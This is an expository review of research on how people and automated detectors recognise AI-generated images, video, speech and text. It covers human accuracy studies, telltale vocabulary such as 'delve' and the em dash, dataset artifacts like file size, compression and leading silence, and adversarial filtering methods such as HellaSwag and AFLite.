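Siwei Lyu, a researcher on the blinking study, writes in a University at Buffalo article (2026) that video generators now produce stable faces without the flicker and warping around the eyes and jaw that once exposed them. He also writes that voice cloning has crossed an "indistinguishable threshold". But people in the listening experiments still do somewhat better than chance, even on commercial voices.

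Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 silent clips, half of them real. The participants' success depended heavily on how a clip had been made:

| Clips | Generator | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Still image turned into video | LTX Video | 79% |
| Real video extended beyond its frame | Wan VACE | 49% |
| Video from a written prompt | Veo 3 | 43% |
| Real footage | – | 64% |

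Sarfraz and colleagues suggest that the animated stills contained recognisable motion cues. That is plausible, but they used a different generator for each technique, so either the generator or the technique could explain the difference. They also didn't ask participants which cues they had used.

The subject of a clip mattered too. People caught 61% of the extended nature scenes but only 32% of the extended historical ones. They also mistook about half of the real nature footage for AI, so the cues they used in landscapes had little validity. But each combination of technique and subject had only two clips, so one unusual clip could have changed the result considerably.

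The researchers report a general bias towards answering "AI", but their overall figures don't support it. Participants answered "AI" for about 57% of the AI clips and 36% of the real ones, which comes to slightly less than half of all clips.

Sound can help people tell whether a video is synthetic. *As Good as a Coin Toss* reports experiments in which 1,276 people judged images, recordings and videos in a format that imitated a news feed. They were right 50.7% of the time on a set of silent videos and 55.9% on the same videos with sound. They also did better when both the picture and the sound were synthetic (49%) than when a synthetic picture came with real sound (43%), which suggests that real sound can make a fake picture more believable. People who said they knew a lot about synthetic media did no better than people who knew nothing about it.

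The table below puts these results on one scale. The values come from group averages, so they are approximate.

| Test | Fakes caught | Real items called fake | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Choong, voices, 2021 | 72.9% | 27.3% | 1.21 | 0.00 |
| Müller and Choong, voices, 2026 | 71.2% | 35.9% | 0.92 | −0.10 |
| Barrington and colleagues, voices | 60.8% | 32.6% | 0.73 | +0.09 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues, video | 57% | 36% | 0.53 | +0.09 |
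| *As Good as a Coin Toss*, all media | 38.8% | 35.4% | 0.09 | +0.33 |

### Which cues might last

A cue should last longer if its cause is hard to remove. Missing blinks came from a gap in the training pictures, which more pictures could fill. The missing pulse stopped working as a cue because face swaps began to preserve finer detail, even though no one was trying to fix it.

Physical consistency looks like a more durable cue, because shadows, reflections and perspective all have to agree with a single three-dimensional scene, and a generator can produce a convincing surface without getting the geometry right. But Kamali and colleagues could find physical errors in only 9% of the harder images from 2024, so even a viewer skilled at spotting such errors could not have used them to judge most of those images. Software that measures angles might find errors that people miss, though it would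 still need testing on each new generator.

Contextual cues depend least on the generator, because improving it does not change whether a claim about time and place is true. A viewer can check who posted a video, whether anyone else filmed the event, and whether the person shown has confirmed it. These checks can also expose a genuine photograph with a false caption. But a deceiver can invent witnesses or generate the same event from several angles. Lyu expects that looking harder at the pixels will not be enough, and that protection will come increasingly from cryptographic signatures that record where a file came from.

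None of these experiments shows that physical consistency or context remains a valid cue as generators improve. Kamali and colleagues studied one period, while Müller and Choong compared two but recorded only the players' verdicts. *As Good as a Coin Toss* deliberately left out captions, comments and any chance to check a source, so its near-chance scores don't measure how well people do with context. A direct test would show people posts with and without that information, using fakes from several successive generators and matched genuine posts. If context remains useful, the advantage it gives should stay about the same as the fakes get newer.

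## Which cues people use in written text

A reader who suspects that AI wrote a text can examine only its wording, structure and content. In early experiments, most people could not use these to recognise AI text. In a 2025 experiment, however, five people rarely missed it. The reasons for the difference are only partly clear.

### Readers at chance

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, had 780 people judge whether a person or a machine wrote each of five texts. The texts were stories, local news articles and recipes, cut to a little over 100 words. People had written half of them, and the rest came from GPT-2 for some readers and GPT-3 for others. Readers were right 58% of the time with GPT-2 and 50% with GPT-3, but they were about equally confident with both.

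In 150 of the explanations that readers gave in the GPT-3 tests, remarks on form, such as spelling and style, were nearly twice as common as remarks on content, although GPT-3 already wrote fluently. Some readers took spelling mistakes as a sign of a careless person, while others took them as a sign of a bad machine.

Clark and colleagues then tried three kinds of brief training. The most effective, three practice texts with the answers explained, raised accuracy to 55%. The hit rate rose from about 36% to 50% and the false-alarm rate from 35% to 39%, so d' rose from roughly zero to 0.27. Readers became slightly more sensitive as well as more suspicious, but the gain was too small to be statistically reliable in any one genre.

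Jakesch and colleagues got similar scores with online profiles and also worked out which cues had misled readers. They asked readers to explain some of their judgements and turned the explanations into measurable features, such as long words or mentions of family. Software could not reliably tell whether a profile made sense, so another 1,300 people labelled profiles as nonsensical, ungrammatical or repetitive. The researchers then used one regression to relate all these features to readers' answers and another to relate them to each profile's true source.

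| Feature of the profile | Odds that readers answered "AI" | Odds that AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | 10.5% higher | 23% higher |
| Repetition | 8% higher | 47% higher |
| Grammatical problems | 5% higher | 15% lower |
| Long words, rare word pairs | Higher | Lower |
| First person, family topics | Lower | No clear difference |

Readers correctly took nonsense and repetition as signs of AI writing, but they linked bad grammar and long words to the wrong source. Jakesch and colleagues estimate that readers could have been right 58.8% of the time, instead of 51.7%, if they had relied only on the two valid cues. The 58.8% figure comes from a rule that calls a profile AI-made if at least a third of the people who labelled it found it nonsensical or repetitive.

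That estimate is generous for a single reader, because each profile had two or three labellers and the rule pools their impressions. On average, a labeller found 13.6% of AI profiles and 9.6% of human ones nonsensical, and found 12.7% of AI profiles and 7.1% of human ones repetitive. Someone using only these two cues would therefore flag at most about ten percentage points more of the AI profiles than of the human ones, for an accuracy of about 55%. The flawed cues reduced accuracy somewhat, but the valid ones were also weak.

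Flawed cues can also be exploited. The researchers trained classifiers to predict readers' answers and used them to select AI profiles likely to seem human. New readers judged 65.7% of these profiles to be human, compared with 51.7% of the real ones, which gives a d' of about −0.36. This did not require a more capable generator, since a mention of family is enough to make a profile seem more human.

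### Five readers who could tell

*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) began with five readers judging whether 60 non-fiction articles were written by AI. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and GPT-4o wrote the other half from the titles and subtitles of the real ones. Four of the readers either didn't use chatbots or didn't use them for writing. They labeled 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones as AI-written. The fifth, who edited AI text every day, made two mistakes.

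To find more such readers, the researchers recruited ten people with a background in editing or writing who often used chatbots. Five of them passed a trial of five articles that had defeated most of the original readers, and four of those went on to get at least 90% right on the full set. So six out of ten experienced users did not qualify, and frequent use is evidently not enough to make someone an expert. (The trial was hard, though, and those who failed it may still have been well above chance.)

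The first 60 articles were used in selecting the experts, so only the other 240 are an independent test. Each row of the table covers 60 articles, half of them human.

| AI articles from | Average expert's hit rate | Average expert's false-alarm rate | Majority vote's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (used for selection) | 93% | 3% | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 10% | 0 |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 95% | 4% | 0 |
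| o1-pro | 79% | 3% | 1 |
| o1-pro, humanised | 74% | 7% | 0 |

The majority vote misclassified one of the 300 articles, but individual experts were less accurate, averaging about 91%. If five readers with that accuracy made independent errors, their majority would be right about 99% of the time.

The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25%, and originality in 24%. They knew which words chatbots overused, such as "testament" and "crucial", whereas the inexperienced readers suspected any fancy word. They also noticed lists of exactly three things, vaguely optimistic endings, and quotations in which every speaker sounded the same. Different experts favoured different cues, which made the vote more robust. Only one expert noticed the recurring names, although Emily or Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70%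 of Claude's.

Paraphrasing, in which GPT-4o reworded its articles sentence by sentence, made almost no difference. For the humanised articles, the researchers paid the experts to list their clues, compiled these into a guide, and told o1-pro to write articles that would fool someone using it. The experts then cited vocabulary in 42% of their correct explanations, compared with 57% for ordinary o1-pro articles, and relied on the clues that remained. For instance, the humanised articles used titles like "Dr." before people's names more often than human writers do.

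Four experts still caught 92.5% of the humanised articles on average, but the fifth caught none. This expert had come to treat contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used both. The same expert had caught 93% of the paraphrased GPT-4o articles but only 17% of the ordinary o1-pro ones. An expert can evidently lose nearly all their skill from one model to the next, and a majority vote will not show the loss.

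### Generators, readers or length

Readers in 2025 did no worse than those in 2021, so better models are not always harder to detect. Perhaps the newer models were more capable but also had a more recognisable style. Clark and colleagues had GPT-3 imitate three human examples of each genre, and Jakesch and colleagues trained models to write profiles. Russell and colleagues gave theirs little more than a title, a length and the name of a publication, which left more room for a chatbot's usual style. Some of that style may come from preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that people rate highly. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review, reports evidence that this training contributed to models' overuse of certain words, though the mechanism is uncertain.

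A larger model can be easier to spot. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, had one Italian reader compare human news articles with AI versions. The reader was right 88% of the time when the AI was a small model adapted to Italian, and 100% when it was GPT-4o. But with tweets in Arabic dialects, GPT-4o was harder to detect than a smaller model.

Russell's experienced and inexperienced readers performed very differently on the same 60 articles, so the difference must come from the readers rather than the generators. It is less clear that using chatbots caused it. The comparison involves four inexperienced readers and five experienced ones, and the researchers had selected most of the experienced readers for their success. People with a good ear for style may also be more likely to take up editing AI text. One of the inexperienced readers used chatbots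 daily, but not for writing, which suggests that the kind of use matters.

Effort may also have helped. Russell and colleagues paid readers $2 per article, asked them to explain each answer in a paragraph, and gave them a week for each set of 60. Clark's readers earned $1.25 in total for five texts. Loth and colleagues found that accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 texts and declined after about 30, when readers increasingly answered "fake". But Russell's inexperienced readers remained near chance with the same pay and task as the experts.

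That leaves length and genre. Ippolito, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, found that people do better with longer excerpts. A simple model gives an idea of how much this could matter. If every 100 words provides an equal and independent piece of evidence, a reader's sensitivity grows with the square root of the number of pieces:

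d' for n pieces = √n × d' for one piece

Russell's articles averaged about 750 words, so n is 7.5 and d' should be about 2.7 times as high as on 100 words. Clark's best-trained readers would go from 0.27 to 0.74, or about 64% accuracy. The experts' average hit and false-alarm rates on the 240 independent articles give a d' of about 2.6, which would shrink to 0.95 on 100-word texts, or about 68% accuracy. Length could therefore account for much of the gap between the studies, but longer texts wouldn't help readers who have no skill to begin with. The model is crude, since some cues, such as a formulaic ending, don't appear in a short extract.

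Even experts can do little better than chance at recognizing AI text in some genres. Wang and colleagues tested 19 language-technology researchers and students in nine languages, mostly with pairs of texts. Participants averaged 87.6%, which would correspond to about 79% on single texts if every test had used pairs. But they scored 50.1% on Arabic tweets, which were short, and 50.7% on Vietnamese Wikipedia articles, compared with 80.3% on Vietnamese news. The researchers suggest that AI versions of Wikipedia articles resemble the originals because models see so much of Wikipedia in training.

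### "Delve" and the em dash

The experts relied most on vocabulary, so it matters how long a telltale word stays useful. Scientific papers provide the best record of this. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) identified hundreds of words that suddenly became more common in biomedical abstracts after ChatGPT's release. It used these words to estimate that AI had helped write at least 10% of the abstracts from 2024.

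In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) counted marker words in papers from CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction. "Delve", the most famous marker, and its variants rose from 0.07 per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 by 2026. Over the same years, "underscore" rose from 0.12 to 0.83 and then to 1.23. Of 17 markers on a published list, 11 had more than doubled by 2024, but only 6 were still at double their old level in 2026.

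Marker words as a group have lasted longer than "delve". *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026) tracked 31 of them in engineering abstracts. In 2025 they were still about twice as common as the pre-ChatGPT trend predicted. Four equally formal control words, such as "moreover", had become less common than predicted, so a shift toward more formal prose does not by itself explain the result.

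Researchers disagree about why "delve" became less common. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, attribute the decline to writers who learned to avoid the word. In abstracts on the preprint server arXiv, the decline began in April 2024, just after two papers had drawn attention to such words. GPT-4o, which other researchers blame for the decline, didn't come out until May. Writers can also easily reduce their use of these words by instructing the model. When Geng and Trotta told a model not to use four of them, it used them much less, though it didn't stop completely.

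Kosch and colleagues think the models changed. They argue that if writers were removing notorious words, all the markers should have declined, but "underscore" kept rising. This argument is weaker than the one from timing, because writers may have removed only the most notorious words, and Kosch and colleagues did not measure what the models produced. But the events of April 2024 can explain only how the decline began, and later models may have caused the rest of it.

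*LLM Detection as an Intervention* (Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg, 2026) models mathematically how writers respond to detection. Each writer chooses how much of the work to give to AI and how much effort to spend removing a suspicious feature, knowing that too much of it brings a penalty. In the model, the feature becomes more common when AI arrives and less common once people start looking for it. Some writers may even use more AI than before, because removing the feature also improves the AI's output. A decline in the use of "delve" is therefore not evidence that people are writing less with AI.

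Jagadeesan and colleagues also found that words rose and then fell in use on arXiv more often in the era of language models than earlier in the decade. Writers editing the words out could produce this pattern, but so could developers training models to use them less, and both probably played a part. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to give the same prompts to successive versions of a model and count the words in the unedited output.

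The em dash became more common just as "delve" was disappearing. Czuma (2026), in *Em-ergence of the em-dash*, found em dashes in the discussion sections of about 4% of medical preprints through 2023, 8% in 2024, and 20% in 2025. Russell's experts, who had learned from the models of 2024, listed dashes among the signs of a human writer. Czuma counted dashes in papers rather than raw AI output, and medical preprints differ from magazine articles. Still, a reader who learned in 2024 to treat dashes as a sign of human writing may well have needed the opposite rule a year later.

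People are also starting to recognize sentence patterns as signs of AI. One of Russell's experts had already noticed the construction "it's not just this, it's this", and *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) documents a rise in antithesis, or paired contrasts, in papers on language technology. A construction is harder to remove than a word because the writer has to rewrite the sentence.

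None of these counts can show who wrote a particular text. Even at CHI's peak rate, "delve" would appear in only about one in 22 articles of 700 words, so its absence meant very little. Seeing such a word could also mislead readers. When Russell's experts wrongly flagged a human-written article as AI-generated, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because the author had used a word like "delve" or "crucial".

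### Whether the skill lasts

Russell's experts had learned cues that apply to more than one model. Four of them had never used Claude, and three of those four caught at least 97% of its articles. The fourth relied more on words that models favour, caught 80%, and wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles. OpenAI released o1-pro during the study, so the experts could not have practised on it, but four of the five still detected its articles well.

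The simpler explanation for this is that the models have similar styles, though it might also be a general ability to recognise machine writing. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) found that the models it compared differed less from one another than human speakers do, so someone who knows one chatbot's style knows a good deal about the others. Every model in Russell's test also dated from 2024, so the experts never faced a much later generation.

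No study from 2026 seems to have repeated Russell's design with current models. Loth and colleagues published an experiment in 2026, but its newest generator was GPT-4o. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examines Amazon reviews that accuse books of being AI-written, but does not establish whether the reviewers had recognised AI text. Yuan and colleagues found that language models used as detectors miss more texts by 2026 models than by older ones, but human readers may use different cues.

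For now, the skill seems to combine knowledge of a family of similar generators with a habit of checking several cues at once. Lists of words typical of AI text need updating most often. Noticing that all the quotations in an article sound like the same person may stay useful for longer, because it doesn't depend on any one word, but nobody has tested this across generations of models. People who edit AI text for a living may stay up to date without trying, because they see each new model's writing at work. The most informative readers to test would be those who used chatbots heavily in 2024 and then stopped. If their skill is general, they should do as well on articles from 2026 as people who never stopped.

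## Cues left by the way a dataset was assembled

Judges can also score well by using differences that the test's builders introduced. If the real photographs come from one website and the fakes come straight from a generator, the two groups may differ in file format, dimensions or subject. Such a difference is a dataset artifact, which would disappear if the real and fake items were collected, edited and saved in the same way, whereas a generator artifact such as a sixth finger would remain.

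Dataset artifacts make staleness harder to study. A detector that relies on an artifact can fail on a later test because the builders of that test saved their files differently, even if the newer fakes are no harder to detect.

### File size

In *File Size as a Potential Dataset Bias in Audio-Visual Deepfake Data* (2026), Astrid and Foteinopoulou tried to separate real videos from fakes without examining their content. They found that fakes in the 1M-Deepfakes Detection Challenge set tend to have larger files. Ranking the videos by file size alone gave an AUC of 0.70, and dividing size by duration raised it to 0.91. The corresponding figures for FakeAVCeleb were 0.66 and 0.86. In DFDC, file size was no better than guessing, so large files are not a general property of deepfakes.

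The cause of the difference in file size is unknown. The makers of both affected sets produced fakes from existing videos, so extra processing or different compression settings may be responsible. It is also unclear whether detectors benefit from the difference, because those that analyse only the decoded pictures and sound have no access to file size. Astrid and Foteinopoulou did not test such detectors on files matched for size, so it is not known how far scores would fall.

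Testing on a second dataset might not expose the problem. A simple formula fitted to size and duration in the 1M set reached an AUC of 0.85 on FakeAVCeleb, and one fitted to FakeAVCeleb reached 0.87 on the 1M set. Neither formula used the content of a video, yet researchers often take success on a second dataset as evidence that a detector has learned something general.

### Compression and dimensions

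The GenImage collection stores its real photographs as JPEG files, which lose some detail in compression, and its fakes as PNG files, which lose none. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) tested whether detectors had learned this difference. When they compressed the fakes, even lightly, the detectors classified many more of them as real.

The researchers also compressed real photographs stored as PNG, to check whether compression had only destroyed the generator artifacts. A detector trained on Midjourney images recognised 80% of these photographs as real before compression, 95% after light compression and 100% after heavy compression. Real photographs contain no generator artifacts, so the detector must have treated compression as a sign of a real image.

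Image dimensions were also a cue in GenImage. Each generator produces square images of a fixed size, while the real photographs vary in their dimensions. Detectors mistook real photographs for fakes more often when the photographs were about as large as the fakes used in training.

Grommelt and colleagues retrained the detectors on real and fake images with the same JPEG quality and similar dimensions. Average accuracy across GenImage's generators rose from 72% to 83%, although the training set had shrunk from about 320,000 images to 75,000. Accuracy fell only where using compression or size as a cue had helped. Detectors trained on Stable Diffusion, for example, lost about seven points on images from Wukong, which are the same size as Stable Diffusion's. Removing a dataset artifact can therefore raise or lower a score, depending on whether the test items share the artifact.

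Cues from dataset assembly may explain some of the failures that look like staleness. Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026) found in *BIAS-ID* that AIDE gives lower fakeness scores to both real and fake images as JPEG compression increases. Compression may therefore have contributed to AIDE's failure on the JPEG images of AIGI-26. AIDE's recovery after retraining does not show whether compression or the newer generators mattered more, because retraining would help with either.

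Sometimes the effect of these cues on a detector's score cannot be separated out afterwards. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.996 for a detector on Flickr portraits and StyleGAN faces. It also reports that all the real files share one table of JPEG settings and all the fakes share another, so a program could sort them by those settings alone. Its authors cannot tell how much the AUC depends on this difference.

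### Silence

In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) found that the real recordings in ASVspoof 2019, a standard collection of real and synthetic speech, had longer silences at the start and end than the synthetic ones. Developers usually design speech generators to produce no such silence. A small neural network given only the length of the opening silence had an equal error rate of 15.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where a detector misses the same share of fakes as it wrongly flags of real recordings.

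Full detectors also depended on silence. Trimming it from the test recordings raised one detector's equal error rate from 7.4% to 35.3%. The error rate of another detector, RawNet2, rose from 3.6% to 15.5% when the researchers trained it on trimmed recordings.

A detector that fails on speech with the silence trimmed may have ignored other evidence, or there may be little other evidence to find. Elabid and Arar (2026) distinguished these possibilities in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* by training and testing detectors both with and without the silence. The table shows the equal error rates for one version.

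| | Tested with silence | Tested without silence |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with silence | 1.5% | 7.8% |
| Trained without silence | 5.4% | 6.0% |

Trimming silence from the test recordings lowered the first detector's score by 6.3 points, and retraining recovered only 1.8 of them. The detector had relied on silence, but the task was also harder without it. Across the 24 versions tested, the loss from trimming ranged from 6.3 points for this detector to 19.9.

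The shortcut does not work on In-the-Wild, a collection of clips of public figures, where classifiers that used only silence had error rates of 49% to 58%. The fakes in that collection typically begin with more silence than the real clips.

Silence also affected a comparison between people and machines. *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (Müller, Pizzi and Williams, 2021) describes the listening game that Müller and Choong later repeated. A detector that could use the silence was 95% accurate, compared with 80% for people. A detector without access to it performed much like people and struggled with many of the same fakes. The two detectors also seem to have had different designs, so silence may not explain the whole difference between them, but reporting only the first detector's result would have greatly exaggerated the machine's advantage.

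### Edited pictures with their original background

Inpainting uses a generator to replace part of a picture. Most current tools also alter the rest slightly. They convert the whole picture into a compact code with a program called an autoencoder, generate the new part in that code, and rebuild the entire picture. The rebuilt version loses some fine detail everywhere, including the faint noise from the camera's sensor.

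In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) tested whether detectors respond to the new content or to this loss of detail by restoring the original pixels outside the edited region and leaving the synthetic part unchanged. They assembled 30,000 sets of images, each containing the photograph, the ordinary edit and the edit with its background restored. All three versions went through the same JPEG processing.

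The accuracy of a detector called Corvi2023 fell from 94% on one edit to 55% on the other, and that of two commercial services fell from 91% and 93% to about 55%. A detector that recognised synthetic content should have done about equally well on both. The researchers then tested Corvi2023 while varying the content and the background separately.

| Image | Flagged as fake |
|---|---|
| Untouched photograph | 1% |
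| Photograph passed through the autoencoder, with no edit | 91% |
| Ordinary edit | 89% |
| Ordinary edit with real content put back in the edited region | 88% |
| Edit with the original background restored | 11% |

Removing all the synthetic content barely changed the detector's results, but restoring the background made it miss most of the fakes. The detector had mainly learned to recognise pictures that had been through an autoencoder.

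This trace falls between the two kinds of artifact. It comes from the generator, but it behaves like a dataset artifact because it would no longer separate real from fake if the real photographs went through the same autoencoder. It is reasonable evidence that a certain kind of tool was used, but not that any particular object in the picture is false. Genuine photographs could also be misclassified. *REALIS* (2026), a paper on a collection of 1.43 million images, warns that compression software based on neural networks may leave new traces that trigger false alarms.

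The synthetic regions do contain evidence, since a detector that Nebioglu and colleagues trained on crops of those regions was 89% accurate on similar crops. But the best of four detectors trained on whole pictures with the original background was only 75% accurate on such pictures. Some ordinary editing programs already preserve the background, so a test that includes only fully rebuilt pictures will overstate how well detectors handle edited pictures in circulation.

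People also did worse on the restored pictures. The researchers asked 153 participants to judge whether 20 images each were real or AI-edited. Participants caught 63.8% of the ordinary edits and 56.2% of those with restored backgrounds. They wrongly flagged 28.4% of the real photographs, which gives a d' of 0.92 for the ordinary edits and 0.73 for the restored ones.

Nebioglu and colleagues describe participants' 56.2% as close to guessing and compare it with the detectors' 55%. But 56.2% is a hit rate, and it is about twice the false-alarm rate. With equal numbers of real photographs and restored edits, participants would be right about 64% of the time. Their d' implies an AUC of about 0.70, compared with 0.52 for the detector Corvi2023. People therefore kept most of their modest ability, although the detector, which had started out much better than they were, lost nearly all of its ability.

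The effect on people was largest when the unedited background contained a face. On those pictures, the hit rate fell from 70.6% to 55.1%, but on indoor scenes without faces it barely changed (57.9% to 57.3%). The autoencoder had visibly distorted some faces outside the edited region, and restoring the pixels repaired them, so participants had apparently been noticing damage to the real part of the picture.

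### Differences that people can notice

People can notice some of these cues, such as tighter framing in one group of portraits or shorter length in one group of texts, but they can't see others, such as a table of JPEG settings. In a PubMed collection described in *SMLT-MUGC* (2024), human texts average 133 tokens (words or parts of words) and machine texts average 105. If the lengths were normally distributed with the reported spreads, someone shown one text of each kind could identify the machine text about 62% of the time by always picking the shorter one, without reading either. Another dataset, used in *Multi-head Span-based Detector for AI-generated Fragments in Scientific Papers* (2024), contains machine-generated summaries with many stray symbols that anyone would notice.

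These differences can lower people's scores as well as raise them. If the fakes are polished studio portraits and the real pictures are holiday snapshots, people who associate polish with AI will do well. If the builders replace the snapshots with professional photographs, the same people will mistake more real pictures for fakes, although neither they nor the generator has changed. Tone could have the same effect in text if, for example, the human items are angry product reviews and the AI items are polite ones.

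Feedback lets people learn the differences during the test. In Müller and Choong's listening game, the real clips came from three collections, and most of the fakes came from one of those and a fourth collection. One of the real collections, LJSpeech, contains only recordings of one woman reading aloud. Players saw the right answer after every clip, and accuracy rose from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% among those who had played more than 15. They may have learned to hear synthesis, or to recognise that reader and the sound of each collection. Accuracy may also have risen because better players stayed longer.

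### Making real and fake items comparable

The first step is to match the content of the real and fake items. *REALIS*, like Livernoche and colleagues' test of people, uses fakes generated from descriptions of real images, and it applies the same filters to both classes. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) does this on a smaller scale for a test of people, with 50 descriptions that each cover one real and one AI image, spread evenly over four types of scene. For face swaps, *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (Pirogov and Artemev, 2025) matched the two people by gender and, where the data allowed, by age and race. Builders of text datasets should match the classes by topic, genre and length, and remove web addresses and odd spacing from both.

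The second step is to give both classes the same technical history. Converting everything to one format at the end may not be enough. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) describes a collection in which the real images were WebP files and the fakes were JPEGs. Saving both as JPEG would have compressed the fakes twice on the same pixel grid, giving detectors a new shortcut. It is safer to start with uncompressed originals and then apply identical cropping, resizing and compression. Builders also have to check that files presented as uncompressed were not compressed earlier. Ricker and colleagues had to exclude one group of supposedly uncompressed fakes that had previously been JPEGs.

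Third, builders should remove file names, dates, camera details and software labels. The JPEG settings will remain because a program needs them to open the file, so builders still need to re-encode all the files identically.

The fourth step is to train a simple classifier on the suspected nuisance feature alone, such as file size or the length of the opening silence, and test it on separate items. An AUC well above 0.5 means that the feature helps predict the labels. Builders can repeat this for duration, resolution, frame rate and other basic properties, and publish the results beside the detectors' scores. An AUC near 0.5 rules out only that feature as a cue, and only in the form tested. For example, file size looked much less informative in the 1M set until Astrid and Foteinopoulou divided it by duration.

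A high AUC still does not prove that a detector uses the feature. To check that, researchers can change the feature and see how the detector's fakeness scores move. Ricker and colleagues add two averages:

bias = mean change on real items + mean change on fakes

If compression only hides evidence, scores for real items rise towards 0.5 and scores for fakes fall towards it, so the changes roughly cancel out. If the detector treats compression as a sign of a real image, both scores fall. The researchers trained three detectors to demonstrate this. Ignoring its sign, the bias averaged across compression levels was 0.05 for a detector trained on evenly processed images, 1.06 for one trained on compressed real images and uncompressed fakes, and 0.88 for one trained on the reverse. They then tested six published detectors for sensitivity to compression, resizing, rotation and loss of colour, and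 found some bias in all six.

### What matching can spoil

Processing real and fake recordings identically can also remove evidence that judges would have in ordinary use. Müller and colleagues point out that recorded silence contains faint room noise and traces of the microphone, which a speech generator may fail to imitate. They recommend giving real and fake recordings similar lengths of silence, which removes length as a shortcut but keeps this evidence. Elabid and Arar warn that their stricter settings for trimming silence may also have cut quiet speech.

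Heavy compression can erase the pixel patterns that distinguish a generated image. A low score on compressed items may be accurate for a platform that compresses every upload, but too low for a court that has the original file. Removing metadata prevents a fact-checker from using the camera record, which might have shown whether the image was generated.

Tests that match the subjects of real and AI images may underestimate how well people recognise fakes in a real feed. Fakes in circulation may favour celebrities, disasters and other subjects that attract attention, and a sensible viewer might be more suspicious of images of those subjects. Matching removes that clue, which is useful for studying perception.

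Builders can prepare two versions of a test, one with matched items and one with items as people would encounter them. Separate but similar groups of people would each take one version, while builders could run detectors on both. If a detector does much better on the unmatched version, a buyer should find out which unmatched difference it is using and whether that difference will exist in the buyer's own material.

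## Selecting hard items by adversarial filtering

Matching real and fake items removes the shortcuts that a test's builders have thought of, while adversarial filtering can also remove shortcuts that nobody has noticed. The builders have a judge, either a detector or a panel of people, classify a large pool of existing items, and they keep only the items it gets wrong. They don't have to work out why the others were easy. Filtering reliably makes a test harder, but it doesn't necessarily make it a better measure of detection.

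### SWAG and HellaSwag

The method comes from tests of language models. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, wanted questions that people would find easy and machines would find hard. Each question gives the start of a video caption and four possible endings. In the test questions, the right ending comes from the real caption and a language model wrote the wrong ones. Machine-written endings have habits of style, so a program could pick out the human one without understanding the scene. To prevent this, the researchers generated 1,023 wrong endings for each caption and searched for the least recognisable:

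1. Give each caption a starting set of wrong endings from its pool.
2. Split the captions at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
3. Train a classifier on the larger part to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
4. In the smaller part, find wrong endings that the classifier rates below the real one. Replace up to two per caption with endings from the pool that it rates higher.
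5. Make a new random split and repeat until the classifier's accuracy stops falling.

The classifier combined four simple models that used features such as length and common words. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Crowd workers then checked the remaining endings, and the researchers dropped any that were gibberish or better than the real one. People got 88% of the final questions right, while the best models of the time got less than 60%.

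BERT, a stronger language model, soon scored 86%. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) found that BERT was still right 75% of the time when given only the four endings, without the start of the caption. It had evidently learned differences in style that the simpler filter had missed.

The researchers then repeated the filtering with BERT as the classifier. On endings from SWAG's original generator, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%, because the pool did not contain enough convincing endings. On endings from a newer generator, OpenAI's first GPT model, it fell below 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Filtering an old collection of fakes can therefore pick out the most convincing ones, but it can't make them resemble a newer generator's output.

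The resulting test, HellaSwag, used the newer generator and the stronger filter. People scored 95.6% and BERT 47.3%. But this filter missed shortcuts too. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) removed the question from each item or replaced it with filler text, and about 68% of models' answers stayed the same. OLMo 2 picked the right ending about 65% of the time without the question and 87% with it.

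### AFLite

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, introduced a lighter version called AFLite. It deletes whole items and needs no pool of replacements, which suits tests of fakes, since their builders usually start with finished images or texts. The steps below use the settings that Sakaguchi and colleagues chose for their sentence puzzles:

1. Use a neural network to turn each item into a list of numbers that describes it.
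2. Train a simple classifier on 10,000 randomly chosen items and have it predict the labels of the rest. Do this 64 times with different random choices.
3. Give each item a predictability score, which is the share of these predictions that were correct.
4. Delete the 500 items with the highest scores, but only those that score at least 0.75.
5. Repeat with the remaining items until fewer than 500 qualify for deletion or fewer than 10,000 are left.

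If the classifiers predict an item's label 50 times and get it right 45 times, the item's score is 0.9 and AFLite may delete it. The score counts only predictions by classifiers that were not trained on the item, because a classifier might have memorised an item it was trained on. Sakaguchi and colleagues applied AFLite to about 47,000 puzzles and kept 12,282.

*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) provides the best evidence that AFLite removes shortcuts. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues applied AFLite to SNLI, a test in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A model that sees only the second sentence should score little better than the 33% or so expected from guessing. Such a model scored 72% before filtering and 48.5% afterwards.

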